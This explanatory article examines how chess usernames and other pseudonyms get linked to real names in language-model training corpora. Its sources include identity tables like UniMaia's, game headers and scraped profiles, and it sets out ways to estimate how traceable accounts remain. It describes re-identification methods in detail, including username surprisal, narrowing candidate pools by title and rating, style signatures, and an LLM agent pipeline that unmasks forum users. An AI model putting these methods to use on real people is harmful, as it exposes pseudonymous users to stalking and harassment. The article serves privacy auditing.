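# Privacy risks of linking pseudonymous usernames to real names in language-model training data

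## What a username hides and how training data can expose it

A username is the name an account shows publicly on a website, forum or game server. Many people pick one unrelated to their legal name and keep it for years, and other users come to recognise it, usually without knowing whose it is. Much of what people write and play under these names now ends up in the datasets that companies and researchers use to train AI models, and some of those datasets also contain the real names of the people behind the accounts.

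In this invented example, a hospital pharmacist named Ines plays chess online most evenings as copperheron. She uses the same username on a forum where she complains about hospital management and once asked about a medicine she takes herself. Her chess opponents do not know that she works at a hospital, and none of her colleagues there know about the account.

Ines is pseudonymous, meaning she acts under a lasting invented name that someone could still connect to her. The chess site probably holds her email address, and a friend or two has watched her play. Every game and post also stays attached to the same name, so clues accumulate. An act or record is anonymous only if nobody could connect it to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. European data-protection law uses the same test to decide what counts as personal data. People often call accounts like copperheron anonymous,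 which causes trouble for anyone who handles data. If a researcher replaces "copperheron" with "user 4417" throughout a dataset, the data is still pseudonymous, because all of Ines's games and posts remain grouped together as one person's records. Connecting such a group of records, or a username, to its owner is called re-identification.

Chess accounts come with facts that can help identify their owners. FIDE, the international chess federation, awards titles for strong results, and players keep them for life. The highest is grandmaster (GM). A rating is a number that estimates playing strength and rises or falls with a player's results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% against them. FIDE rates games played in person, while chess websites calculate their own ratings, so one player may have several.

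A title shrinks the candidate pool, the set of people or accounts that someone searches for a match, though none of this information sounds sensitive and FIDE publishes its own lists. Even on a site with millions of players, an account with "GM" beside its username belongs to one of the world's roughly 2,000 grandmasters. If the owner mentions being a woman, the pool falls to a few dozen, since only 44 grandmasters were women as of 2025. Ines holds a lesser title, so her pool is larger, but her country and approximate age would reduce it quickly.

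### From a corpus to a model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Its developers collect text or records into a training corpus and split it into short pieces. The model predicts each piece from those before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct piece more likely. After an enormous number of these small adjustments, the model can write fluently because its parameters encode grammar, facts and habits of phrasing from the corpus.

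Nobody labels which patterns in the training data a model should learn. If "copperheron" often appears beside Ines's full name, the model can learn that pairing like any other pattern. Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training content that someone can later extract, and here that content is a username paired with a real name.

Language models can also be trained on data other than prose. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes chess language models that learn to predict the next move in game records from PGNMentor, an archive, and the playing sites Chess.com and Lichess, partly to reproduce the style of individual grandmasters. It also describes separate diagnostic tools that try to predict who is playing from the moves alone. A game record without a name may therefore still contain information about the player.

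### Three places where a link can come out

Ines's name can become linked to the username copperheron in a published dataset, in a trained model, or through an investigation that somebody runs with a capable model. The distinction matters because a fix for one may do nothing for the others.

A published dataset exposes usernames most directly when it combines a collection of games or posts with an identity table, a file that pairs usernames with real names and often with titles and ratings. Anyone who downloads the dataset can search for a username and read the name beside it, without a model or any particular skill. The link may also appear in ordinary prose, such as a club newsletter that congratulates a player on a tournament result and mentions her username. Even if each fact was already public, the link is easier to find in one searchable file than across several thousand club pages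 that nobody had reason to read together. Once other people have copies, the publisher can correct only its own.

Training can store the link between a username and a real name in a model's parameters. Someone who has never seen the dataset can then ask the model who plays as copperheron. The model may answer correctly, refuse, or give a plausible name with no basis, and the person asking has no dataset entry to check the answer against. Keeping the dataset private does not rule this out, and deleting the file afterwards does not change a model that has already trained on it. A pairing that occurs only once in a huge corpus may not be recoverable, but only testing the model can settle whether it is.

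A capable model may be able to identify the person behind a username without a table linking usernames to real names. Over five years, copperheron has mentioned night shifts, a tram line and a tournament the previous weekend, and has asked about dosages. Each remark fits thousands of people, but together with the tournament's public results, they may fit only one. A patient person could always have done this, but Ines was protected because nobody would spend days investigating a pharmacist's chess account.

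That protection is called practical obscurity. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the assumption that re-identification is possible in theory but impractical to carry out broadly. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to everything a person leaves on the web. Fragments that are harmless on their own can reveal intimate details when combined, and people have long stayed private because gathering the fragments takes a lot of work. A European court accepted a version of this idea in a 2014 case the paper cites, in which a man objected that a Google search brought up a 1998 newspaper notice about his debt. Although the notice was public, the court found that the search engine interfered with his privacy by gathering scattered sources under his name.

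An AI agent, meaning a model that can run searches and use other software over many steps, makes it easy to gather clues about who is behind a username. It can also infer a link that appears in no dataset. For example, Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the tech writer Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 unpublished 150-word passages of her own, and it named her as their author each time. Piper is an easy case because she has published a great deal under her real name, and Semafor adds that the model could not identify people who had no such writing.

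When a model correctly names an account's owner, outsiders can rarely tell whether it inferred the name from clues or recalled it from training, because developers rarely disclose enough about their corpora. Lermen and colleagues raise this problem about their own experiments. The owner is exposed either way, but the difference matters to people who maintain datasets. Deleting the owner's row from an identity table can prevent a model from recalling that row, but it does not remove the clues in the owner's posts.

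### Who stands to lose

The danger depends partly on what the searcher already knows. Someone annoyed by copperheron on the forum may want to find out who is behind the username. A stalker who knows who Ines is may look for her username, because the account would show when she is awake, what worries her and which tournament she plans to attend. An advertiser or a fraudster may care little about her name at first and simply want to link copperheron to her accounts on other sites. Lermen and colleagues treat these as separate settings with separate threats. Linking accounts is more dangerous than it may look, because a detail that later identifies her on one account would identify her on all of them.

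People who keep parts of their lives separate have the most obvious stake in staying pseudonymous. If Ines's username is linked to her name, her employer can read her complaints and her colleagues can read about her medicine. A teacher with political opinions or a patient in a support group faces the same risk. Lermen and colleagues name activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers among those who depend on staying unidentified, and they list harms including stalking, harassment, government surveillance, manipulative advertising and personalised scams. Some of the damage can happen without an attacker, because people who expect to be identified write less, and that alone can empty a forum for patients or dissidents.

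A username can protect privacy that matters even in online chess. A titled player may use an unknown username to practise an opening before a tournament without showing it to rivals, or to lose badly without being recognised. A dataset that links the player's name to those games lets any future opponent study the preparation.

A table that links strong chess players' usernames to their real names will probably include children unless its compiler checks ages. Some players have become grandmasters at twelve, and rating lists contain many players younger than that. A child who picks a username at nine has not thought carefully about what an employer should be able to find when they are twenty-five.

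A wrong link can also harm someone who has nothing to do with the account. Suppose a table pairs copperheron with Dora, who played in the same tournament as Ines. Dora receives the angry messages and perhaps has an awkward meeting at work, and she has no good way to prove that she doesn't own the account. Ines could easily clear her, but only by revealing that the account is hers. Such errors happen when two players share a name, a username passes to a new owner, or somebody records a guess as fact. Unless the compiler adds a column for how sure each link is, a guess looks the same as a confirmed match, and the mistake spreads to every copy of the table.

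### Counting right and wrong matches

Precision and recall distinguish these harms. Precision is the share of proposed matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that the method finds.

In a hypothetical example, a method tries to match 100 pseudonymous chess accounts to a list of registered players that includes the owners of only 40 of them. It proposes names for 25 accounts and abstains on the rest. Twenty of the names are correct, so the method exposes 20 people and links five accounts to the wrong person. Its precision is 20 out of 25, or 80%, and its recall is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If the method requires stronger evidence before proposing a name, it will usually make fewer false matches but also find fewer owners. Researchers therefore often report recall at a fixed precision, such as the share of owners found when 90% of the proposed names are correct.

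A linking method with low recall can still expose many people on a large site. If a million accounts have a match to find, 1% recall exposes ten thousand people.

Precision depends on the share of accounts whose owners are on the list. Suppose two of the five wrong names fell on accounts whose owners were on the list and three fell on the 60 accounts whose owners were not, a rate of one in twenty. If that group grew from 60 to 600 and nothing else changed, the same rate would put wrong names on 30 of them. The method would still find the same 20 owners and make the same two other mistakes, so recall would stay at 50%, but precision would drop to 20 out of 52, about 38%. A method with high precision in a trial where most accounts have a match can therefore produce mostly wrong names on a site where few do. Lermen and colleagues run most of their trials with a true match available for every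 account, which they call a best case, and vary the share of accounts with a match in a separate analysis.

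## Finding where a corpus joins usernames to real names

A team has to find the links between usernames and real names in a training corpus before it can remove or disguise them. Most corpora consist of a main collection of text or records, smaller tables that add information to it, templates that turn records into sentences, and test sets. Many projects also build on an older model that somebody else trained on a different corpus. Any of these parts can contain a link. A link can also appear only when a program combines two parts, neither of which looks alarming on its own.

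A team can start by listing the parts of the corpus and noting which hold usernames, which hold real names, and which hold free text that could contain either. It then checks which parts share a field, such as the username, that would let a program match their rows. After that, it should count people rather than rows, because one player can account for fifty thousand games while a small table can name a new person in every row.

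Column headings don't always reveal links to usernames either. Lichess, whose game archives supply most of the data in the chess projects below, also publishes about six million chess puzzles. The puzzle file has no column for players, but each row includes the web address of the game the puzzle came from, and that page shows both players' usernames.

### Four ways a link gets in

The simplest case is a user who states her name in her profile. Every Lichess account has an optional name field and a short biography. One scraped dataset of Lichess profiles copies both, along with the username, title, thirteen ratings, total playing time, and when the account was created and last used. Users entered the names themselves, and nobody checked them. Some are full names, but others are first names, nicknames or jokes, so a team that treats the whole column as real names will create false links. The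 biographies can reveal more than the name field. Some state that the user is sixteen, and others include an email address or phone number for arranging lessons.

Several grandmasters in the same dataset chose to leave the name field blank, and a table from another source can override that choice without anyone noticing. A scraped copy also keeps the profile as it was on one date. If Ines typed her name on Monday and deleted it on Thursday, a copy from Tuesday still has it.

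Links also turn up in passing, as in a club newsletter's congratulations or a conference biography that mentions the speaker's gaming account. Code is an especially rich source because Git, the software most programmers use to track changes, stores an author name and email address with every change. A programmer sets these once on her computer and may never look at them again. If she entered her legal name and then publishes under a pseudonymous account, every change she makes links the two. The corpus has no column for links like these, so the team has to detect them in the text.

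A third party can join an identity table to the corpus, and the people listed in the table may have disclosed nothing themselves. The UniMaia case below is an example.

Finally, a model can supply a link that no file contained. Developers now use models to write parts of a corpus, so a name that a model inferred or recalled can become training text. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, had a language model describe the playing style in about 3 million game sides, meaning one player's half of a game. A smaller model, trained on those descriptions, then wrote 27 million more. Neither model received a username. The input was the list of moves and a card of measurements, such as when the player castled, so a name was unlikely to appear in the descriptions. Even so, 4.7% of the larger model's descriptions contradicted the board. If the input had included usernames, similar mistakes could have attached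 a stranger's name to a player's games. A team that finds model-written text in its corpus therefore needs to know what the model's input was, in addition to reading the text.

### The UniMaia identity table

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, May 2026) describes a chess model that follows written prompts, for example to play like someone with a particular rating or to use a particular opening. Training it required a prompt for each game, and there were too many games to write the prompts by hand. Siu and Istead instead generated them from the public Lichess archives for 2013 to 2023, which hold about 5.2 billion games. A program picks a game and a template, then fills the template's blanks with facts from the game record, such as the ratings, the opening and the time limit. The training run used about 67 million positions sampled from the games up to 2022.

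The Lichess archives identify players by username. To add real names, Siu and Istead used a separate table of "notable" Lichess users, whose 5,793 entries give identities and historical peak ratings. They list the table's purpose as "player name augmentation".

The templates determine whether a name reaches the model. The larger of two sets has 2,048 templates. Nine features of a prompt can each vary in two ways, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Each combination has versions for common and uncommon openings, each in two paraphrases, for a total of 512 × 2 × 2 = 2,048. Username, real name, title and rating are four of the nine features. If the combinations are evenly spread, 512 templates, a quarter of the set, have room for both a username and a real name, and 128 of those also include the title and rating. One of these templates, filled in for Ines, might introduce a woman FIDE master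 named Ines, alias copperheron, rated 2140, who answers with the Sicilian Defence.

The smaller set has 160 templates that keep most of the facts about a game. Two of the three examples printed from it in the paper appear to place a real name directly beside a username. Each training example was equally likely to use either set. A name can appear only when a player in the game is in the table of notable users, which rules out most games. But Siu and Istead sampled games so that every rating band had good coverage, which gives strong players more weight than their numbers would. The table presumably favors strong players too, so the sampling probably raises how often the link appears in training.

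Someone checking this corpus file by file could easily miss the link between usernames and real names, because it is in neither the games nor the templates. The table that matches them is a small file stored apart from the games, and a program joins the two only while building a prompt. The processed games have 22 fields, with no column for either player, but one field contains the complete original game record, whose header gives both usernames. The matching table is listed on a single line of an appendix table.

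#### Where the table came from

Siu and Istead trace the table to a file that someone shared on a chess forum. They say that the original host and the author are no longer active or identifiable, and that a re-hosted copy exists so that others can reproduce the work. Their reference lists the author as "Unknown" and the year as 2026, with no web address. A reader can't tell from the paper who paired the usernames with real names, who holds the copy now, or how a person on the list could ask to be removed.

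They also call the file "anonymized", but the people listed in it are not anonymous. The program matches the table to games by username and writes real names into prompts, so both must be readable. "Anonymized" may mean that the author's own name is missing, or that someone removed other columns, such as email addresses or notes on how they knew who owned each account. Either way, the file still links usernames to real names. The label matters because reviewers often work from a list of data sources, and seeing "anonymized" beside an item gives them a reason to skip it.

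The paper gives the table's licence as CC0, a notice by which a rights holder gives up copyright. Because the author is unknown, it is unclear who could have given that notice. Even a valid notice would not show whether the listed players agreed to appear.

Siu and Istead also don't report how anyone verified the pairings. Even if 98% of the entries were right, about 116 people would be tied to accounts that belong to someone else. I know of no way to estimate the actual number of errors without the compiler's notes, which is a good reason to be wary of any table that lacks them.

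Neither the paper nor its appendices discuss privacy or consent. The long limitations section covers clumsy grammar in the templates, the cost of the graphics cards and the bias from using one website, but not the people in the table. An appendix prints example prompts containing the usernames of real accounts.

#### What the names added

Siu and Istead give little evidence that the model needed the names. They tested many design choices by changing one thing at a time, but they report no run without the identity table. One of their benchmarks is meant to test whether a model can use player-specific information when the prompt includes identities. It contains 25,000 positions from games with at least one of the most active Lichess accounts. UniMaia predicted the human's move in 49.5% of these positions, more than any other model tested. It also led on the general benchmark, so this result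 doesn't show how much the names helped.

Excluding each side's first five moves changes the ranking, with GPT-3.5, an older general language model, predicting 49.1% of the moves and UniMaia 47.9%. GPT-3.5 received the ratings and the time limit, with question marks in place of the players' names. On a separate benchmark of fast games, the prompt called both players anonymous, and UniMaia still matched the human move about 55% of the time, within a percentage point of the best model. These comparisons mix different models, so they can't prove that names are useless, but they leave a team considering a similar join with no measured benefit from this paper to weigh against the exposure of 5,793 people.

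### What other chess projects did

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ChessGPT*, made an early attempt to train one language model on both chess games and chess writing. Their corpus includes 17.5 million Lichess games and 440,000 games by 245 professionals. They kept the headers of the game records, which include player names and ratings, because ratings indicate how strong the players are. That doesn't justify keeping the names, which they could have removed separately.

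The conversation data consists of 410,000 exchanges from six chess forums on Reddit, with the speakers relabelled "Human 0", "Human 1" and so on. Relabelling removes the most visible usernames but leaves those inside messages, as when one person thanks another by username. It also covers only the conversations, which were used to train the chat version of the model. The base version was trained on the game records and 140,000 forum posts.

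That division matters for UniMaia because Siu and Istead chose the base version of ChessGPT to read their prompts, so UniMaia includes whatever that version retained about players. A review of UniMaia that covered only the files its developers handled would miss a corpus from three years earlier.

Badanin targeted named players more directly by crawling the Chess.com and Lichess accounts of the top 100 players on FIDE's list in October 2026, and found online games for 99 of them. Each of the 602,357 resulting records is paired with a prompt that asks the model to play like the named player, built from 49 templates and a list of name aliases. He released the dataset and the crawler. Crawling a player's games requires deciding which accounts belong to that player, so the project depends on a mapping from usernames to real names, whether or not it exists as a file.

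Unlike UniMaia, CHSM8 comes with a test of how much a player's name improves its predictions. Badanin scored the model on about 1,000 unseen games for each of 20 top players, once with the right name in the prompt and once with another top player's. The model's first choice matched the player's move 55.5% of the time with the right name and 53.7% with the wrong one. The match improved for all 20 players, so the effect is real but small. These players are also among the most thoroughly documented in the world, and many play online under their own names, so the result is weak support for attaching real names to people who play under pseudonyms.

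He also needed usernames elsewhere in the project, but only to count games per account. He kept at most 100 games per account, from 871,497 players in all, so that a few prolific accounts wouldn't dominate the style data. A program can apply this limit and then discard the usernames, since the model doesn't use them.

Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, used the same kind of information to exclude particular players' games. The study tests whether separately trained models of eight elite players can reproduce the games those players have played against one another. The test is valid only if the underlying model has not already seen those games. Hanna therefore compared both usernames in every Lichess game with a curated list of the eight players' known accounts, and discarded any game that matched before any other processing. The list includes accounts whose attribution is uncertain.

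Including uncertain accounts makes sense in a list made for exclusion. If one of them belongs to a stranger, the corpus loses some of the stranger's games and nobody is harmed. In a table used to write names into prompts, the same mistake ties the stranger to a famous name, or a famous player to the stranger's behaviour. Anyone who reused an exclusion list to label people would import all its guesses. Hanna doesn't state where the list came from. Such a list should be protected as carefully as any other identity table.

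| Project | Source of the link | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Siu and Istead | Table of 5,793 entries by an unknown author | A program wrote real names into training prompts |
| Feng and colleagues | Game headers and forum text | Headers stayed intact; conversation speakers became numbers |
| Badanin | Accounts attributed to 99 top players | Each game record gained a prompt naming the player |
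| Hanna | Curated list of eight players' accounts | Matching games left the corpus before training |
| Scraped Lichess profiles | Names and biographies that owners typed | They became columns beside the username |

### Links in general web corpora

People who build chess datasets at least know roughly who is in them. Most language models learn from text that programs collect from billions of web pages, and chess corpora also use such text. Feng and colleagues, for example, extracted chess-related pages from large web collections such as C4 and the Pile.

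The most informative public audit of such a collection covers DataComp CommonPool, which holds 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined about 0.1% of it and found thousands of identity documents, including passports, driving licences and credit cards, and more than 800 job application documents that they could tie to real people. They also estimated that the face-blurring software run on CommonPool had missed about 102 million faces.

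These are not counts of usernames, but the job applications are relevant because a résumé is one of the few documents where people routinely put a legal name next to the address of a code-hosting account or a personal site. If the sample was representative, finding 800 applications in a thousandth of the collection implies about 800,000 overall, and more if the auditors missed some.

A random audit can find no links between usernames and real names even when a corpus contains many. Suppose a team reads 3,000 documents chosen at random and finds no link. If a share p of all documents contained one, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, but in a corpus of 100 million documents, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 100,000 documents with a link.

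Random sampling is also a poor way to find identity tables. If one of those 100 million documents is an identity table, a random sample of 3,000 has a 0.003% chance of including it. That one document could expose more people than thousands of forum posts. The team needs the list of files and joins to find the tables, and random sampling to find the links that people leave in ordinary text.

### Why usernames are hard to detect

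Sampling by hand soon becomes too slow, so teams use software. Usernames are easy to find where they follow a fixed pattern. A game header has a field for each player, Reddit users often write "u/" before a username, and many sites put the username in the address of a profile page. A program that searches for these patterns makes few false matches, but it misses usernames written without them, which is how people usually refer to someone they know.

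A program can instead compare the text with a list of known accounts. This catches bare usernames, but many usernames are ordinary words. If someone on the site has the username "sunday", the program will flag every mention of the day. A third approach uses a model that classifies whether a string refers to an account based on the surrounding words.

Models that detect names in text do better with real names than with usernames because real names repeat. A model's training data includes thousands of people called Maria, usually with a capital letter and often beside a surname or title. People invent usernames to be unlike anyone else's, so a username may not appear in the training data at all. The model must still distinguish it from a product, file name, password or typing error. In "copperheron was up late again", for example, "copperheron" could be mistaken for a bird. Friends also shorten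 usernames, and a program that recognises "copperheron" may miss "heron".

Li and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, trained a detector of personal information in computer code on 12,000 files labelled by crowd workers. Its F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was above 90% for names, email addresses and internet addresses, but about 59% for usernames. The detector often mistook parts of file paths and decorators (code markers that begin with "@") for usernames. Detectors have improved since 2023, but these strings can still look like usernames.

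Newer language models also have trouble with ambiguous names, even real ones. Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested them on short texts containing human names that are easily mistaken for something else. Recall was 20 to 40% lower than for more recognisable names. Many usernames are ambiguous in the same way, so a detector's score on ordinary names doesn't predict how well it will detect them.

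A detector finds a link only if it catches both the username and the real name. If it finds 60% of usernames and 90% of real names, and its misses are independent, it will catch both in only 54% of pairs. Missed usernames make the count of links too low, and they stay in the text if the same detector is later used to scrub it.

False alarms raise the count. The false-discovery rate is the share of flagged items that are wrong, or one minus precision. A team can correct for both false alarms and misses by checking some of the text by hand. Suppose a detector flags 2,000 usernames in a sample. Reviewers check 200 of the flags and find 120 correct, so precision is 60% and about 1,200 of the flags are correct. They also label a separate set of passages from scratch, and the detector finds 75% of the usernames there. The sample therefore contains about 1,200 ÷ 0.75 = 1,600 usernames.

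That correction holds only for the kind of text the reviewers labelled. A detector that finds 75% of usernames in forum posts may find far fewer in code or chess commentary, so each kind of text in the corpus needs its own hand-checked set.

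## Measuring how easily the remaining usernames can be traced

Deleting an identity table like the one behind UniMaia removes the easiest way to trace a username to a name. The corpus still contains usernames, titles, ratings and a long record of what each account played or wrote. Any of these can help someone identify the owner, so a team needs to estimate how much each one helps before deciding what else to remove.

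Bits are a common unit for comparing clues. Each bit halves the pool of candidates. FIDE (2026) counts 1,446,605 active players, so singling out one of them takes log₂(1,446,605), or about 20.5 bits. A clue that fits one player in eight provides three bits. The bits from two clues add up only if the clues are independent. For example, a grandmaster title already implies a high rating, so learning that the rating is high adds little.

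### The username itself

Ines uses copperheron on both her chess site and the hospital forum, and someone who sees both accounts has to judge whether they have the same owner. If hardly anyone would think of a username, two accounts that share it probably belong to one person. *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?* (Perito, Castelluccia and colleagues, 2011) measures this with surprisal, −log₂ P(u), where P(u) is the probability that a random person would choose the username u. A username that one person in a thousand would choose has a surprisal of about 10 bits, and one that one person in a billion would choose has about 30.

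Most usernames are too rare to estimate P(u) by counting how often people choose them, so Perito and colleagues estimated it from the characters. They trained a model on about 10 million Google and eBay usernames to learn how often each character follows the few before it. For example, "h" is very likely after "sara". Multiplying the probabilities of all the characters, which is equivalent to adding up their bits, gives P(u).

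The probabilities in this example, for the username copperheron, are invented but plausible. An initial "c" has a probability of 1/16, which is 4 bits. The other letters of "copper" add 2, 5, 3, 1 and 1 bits, and the last few add little because the word is easy to guess by then. Almost anything could follow "copper", so the "h" adds 6 bits, and "eron" adds 2, 4, 4 and 4. The total is 36 bits, so about one person in 69 billion would choose this username.

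Whether that is rare enough depends on the population, W, which Perito and colleagues set at 1.93 billion, the number of internet users at the time. The expected number of people other than Ines who would choose the username is (W − 1) × P(u), or about 0.03. The probability that a second account named copperheron also belongs to her is therefore 1 ÷ 1.03, or 97%. With six billion people online, which is closer to today's figure, it falls to 92%. Even in the smaller population, about 1,840 other people would be expected to choose a short, common username with only 20 bits of information, so finding it twice is almost no evidence that both accounts belong to the same person.

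People also vary their usernames. Perito and colleagues extended the calculation to pairs such as "sarah" and "sarah2". Their formula simplifies to

P(same owner) = P(u₂|u₁) ÷ [(W − 1) × P(u₂) + P(u₂|u₁)],

where P(u₂|u₁) is the probability that someone with the first username would change it into the second. Suppose one person in a hundred adds a "2", and the extra character makes the new username 5 bits rarer. With 1.93 billion users, the probability that copperheron and copperheron2 have the same owner is then about 92%. For the 20-bit username and its variant, it is about 0.02%.

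Real usernames were closer to copperheron, averaging above 35 bits on both Google and eBay. Across all the services studied, at least three quarters of usernames carried 30 bits or more, enough to single out one person in a billion.

To test linking, the researchers mixed 10,000 pairs of usernames that Google users had listed as their own with 10,000 random pairs. Turning one username into the other took about four single-character edits on average in a genuine pair, compared with twelve in a random pair. The researchers' best method recovered 71% of the genuine pairs with high precision. MIT Technology Review's *How Your Username May Betray You* reports that, for usernames in general, the team could link only about half to another profile, while the rest were too common to tie to one person.

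These tests probably overstate the risk to people who are trying to hide. Someone who lists her other accounts on a public profile may not care whether strangers connect those accounts, and Perito and colleagues could not obtain known pairs from dating or medical sites. Their test also involved only tens of thousands of usernames, and a search across hundreds of millions would return many more similar usernames that belong to other people.

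Some usernames reveal the owner's real name by themselves. Among 2.6 million Google profiles, 70% of usernames contained the owner's first or last name, and 30% were just the two names together. Another 18% combined at least one of the names with digits, often two or four, which suggested a year of birth. Google proposed usernames based on people's names, so the share on a chess site is probably lower. A team can roughly estimate the share in its own corpus by comparing the usernames with lists of common first names and surnames.

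### Title, country and rating

One way to measure how easily an account can be traced is to count the people who match its record. If the record shows a grandmaster title, a country and a FIDE rating, the count would include every grandmaster from that country whose rating is within 20 points of the one shown.

ChessStats, a site built on FIDE's data, counted 88 grandmasters in Russia, 79 in India, 77 in the United States and 47 in China in June 2026. These counts appear to include only active players. For smaller countries, FIDE's *World Statistics Day* gives older counts of 40 in Armenia and 13 in Iceland.

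These counts are not broken down by rating, so suppose that grandmasters' ratings in each country follow a bell curve centred on 2480 with a standard deviation of 80 points. About 20% of them would then be within 20 points of 2480, but less than 3% would be within 20 points of 2640. The table shows how many people would fit, including the account's owner.

| Country | Grandmasters | Fit a rating of 2480 | Fit a rating of 2640 |
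|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 88 | 18 | 3 |
| India | 79 | 16 | 3 |
| United States | 77 | 16 | 3 |
| China | 47 | 10 | 2 |
| Armenia | 40 | 9 | 2 |
| Iceland | 13 | 3 | 1 |

For an American, the title and country together provide about 14 bits of identifying information, because they narrow FIDE's 1.4 million active players to 77. The rating adds about two more bits and leaves 16 people, whom someone could check in an evening. If the username also ends in what looks like a birth year, and those 16 people were born over a span of thirty years, usually only one or two would remain.

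Among the highest-rated players, a rating alone can nearly identify someone. China's top player was rated 2753 in June 2026, while the country's top ten averaged 2667. The other nine therefore averaged about 2657, nearly 100 points lower, so few if any of them could have been within 20 points of the leader.

The pools in the table could be too small, because an account's owner may have retired. ChessBase's undated *Chess Statistics Today* puts the number of active grandmasters at 700 to 1,000 out of at least 1,730, so including retired players could roughly double the pool.

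A bigger problem is that a corpus of online games usually contains the site's rating rather than FIDE's. If an online rating predicts the FIDE rating only to within 100 points, the band around 2480 covers almost 80% of grandmasters, and the American pool is about 61 instead of 16. Exact FIDE ratings with dates are much more revealing, because FIDE publishes new ratings every month and three or four exact values in a row may fit only one person.

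### How someone plays

Thousands of people share any ordinary rating, so this kind of narrowing poses little risk to an untitled amateur, but her moves can still identify her. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes an early test in which researchers trained a separate model to predict the moves of each of 400 Lichess players. They then took games by one of these players and looked for the model that predicted the moves best. This identified the right player 98.3% of the time with 100 complete games, and 11% of the time with ten games and only the moves after the fifteenth.

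The number of games matters so much because each model is only 4 to 5% more accurate on its own player than on other people. Suppose a player makes 40 moves per game and another person's model predicts half of them correctly. Over 100 games, that model gets about 2,000 moves right and her own model gets about 2,090. The gap is 90, while chance typically shifts each count by about 30. Ten shortened games might contain 250 of her moves, so the two models would get about 125 and 131 right. The gap is then only 6, while chance would typically shift each count by about 8.

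McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, avoided training a model for each player by adapting a technique for recognising people by their voices. Their network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers. They trained it on 63.7 million games by 16,181 amateurs, so that games by the same player produced similar lists and games by different players produced dissimilar ones. Averaging the lists from one player's games gives a signature for that player. To identify an unknown player, the researchers computed a signature from that player's games and picked the candidate with the nearest one. The network works equally well on players whose games were not in its training data.

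In the tests below, the researchers had 100 games by the unknown player and 100 by each candidate.

| Candidate pool | Moves used | Correct first guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2,844 amateurs with at least 10,000 games each | All | 98% |
| Same 2,844 amateurs | From move 15 | 86% |
| 41,184 amateurs with at least 1,000 games each | From move 15 | 54% |
| 2,157 players from online leaderboards | From move 15 | 31% |

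Players can be identified from complete games without a neural network. A tally of each player's first five moves picked out the right person 93% of the time among the 2,844 amateurs, because people repeat their favourite openings. Accuracy rose steeply with the number of games and began to level off at about 50.

Keen chess players often have several accounts, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that the method could connect a private one to a main one, exposing ideas the player is testing or the hours when they are online. They expect that people who want to stay anonymous would be surprised by how few games it takes to identify them. They chose chess partly because exposure usually does less harm there than in areas such as driving or phone location data.

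The tests don't show how well the method would link two accounts, because each player's known and unknown games came from the same pool, split at random. Someone who opens a second account to practise may play differently there. When the researchers divided one player's games as White according to the first move, the two signatures were as far apart on average as those of different people. The network also had to name someone every time. At its 54% success rate, it would name the wrong person for about 19,000 of the 41,184 amateurs.

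The 2022 paper promised to release the models, but *Mixture of Masters* reports that neither the code nor the models are public and that its researchers could not reach the 2022 team. It also describes a later system, by Omi and colleagues, that exceeded 90% accuracy among about 47,800 players, mostly amateurs. That system used complete games, so its accuracy isn't comparable to the 54%.

Elite players are harder to tell apart, and *Mixture of Masters* gives several reasons. Grandmasters have studied the same opening theory and agree on the best reply in many positions, so they often play the same moves. After one side makes a serious mistake, the rest of the game is largely forced, which leaves little room for style. Top players also vary their openings, and a grandmaster's most common opening usually accounts for only 2 to 5% of their games with a given colour. The researchers trained a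 recogniser on 1,000 games by each of ten grandmasters. The right player was among its top three guesses 68% of the time and its top five 80% of the time, compared with 30% and 50% for random guessing.

Titles therefore narrow the pool most for players who are harder to recognise from their moves than ordinary amateurs. The 31% success rate for leaderboard players came from a pool of 2,157. If title, country and rating have already reduced the pool to 16, there are far fewer candidates to match a signature against. Neither group of researchers tested that combination, so a team should not treat the 31% as an upper limit.

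### What someone writes

Forum posts and profile biographies contain clues that have nothing to do with chess. Lermen and colleagues match such text to a person in four stages. The Extract stage uses a language model to summarise what an account's posts reveal about its owner. The Search stage compares that summary with those of all the candidates and produces a shortlist. The Reason stage uses a stronger model, which picks the best candidate on the list or abstains. The Calibrate stage ranks the proposed matches by confidence, so that the researchers can discard the weak ones.

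The researchers also let an AI agent search the whole web. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the accounts, and asked the agent who the owners were. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. On Reddit, the agent identified 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people who had posted about their careers.

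The four-stage method went in the opposite direction, from a known person to an unknown account. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, the method found the accounts of 45.1% of the owners. An older method, adapted from a 2008 study that linked Netflix ratings to named film reviews, found 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning stage, since search alone found only 4.4%. A separate experiment in the same paper gives 33.0% at the same precision and pool size, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

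Recall fell only gradually as the pool of candidates grew. At 90% precision, the method found 68.3% of owners among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project about 45% recall among a million candidates, but they did not test a pool that large.

The amount of text mattered more. Another test split each Reddit user's posts about films into two halves and measured how often the method could match them. At 90% precision, it matched the halves for 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves, and for 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

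#### Why real accounts are harder

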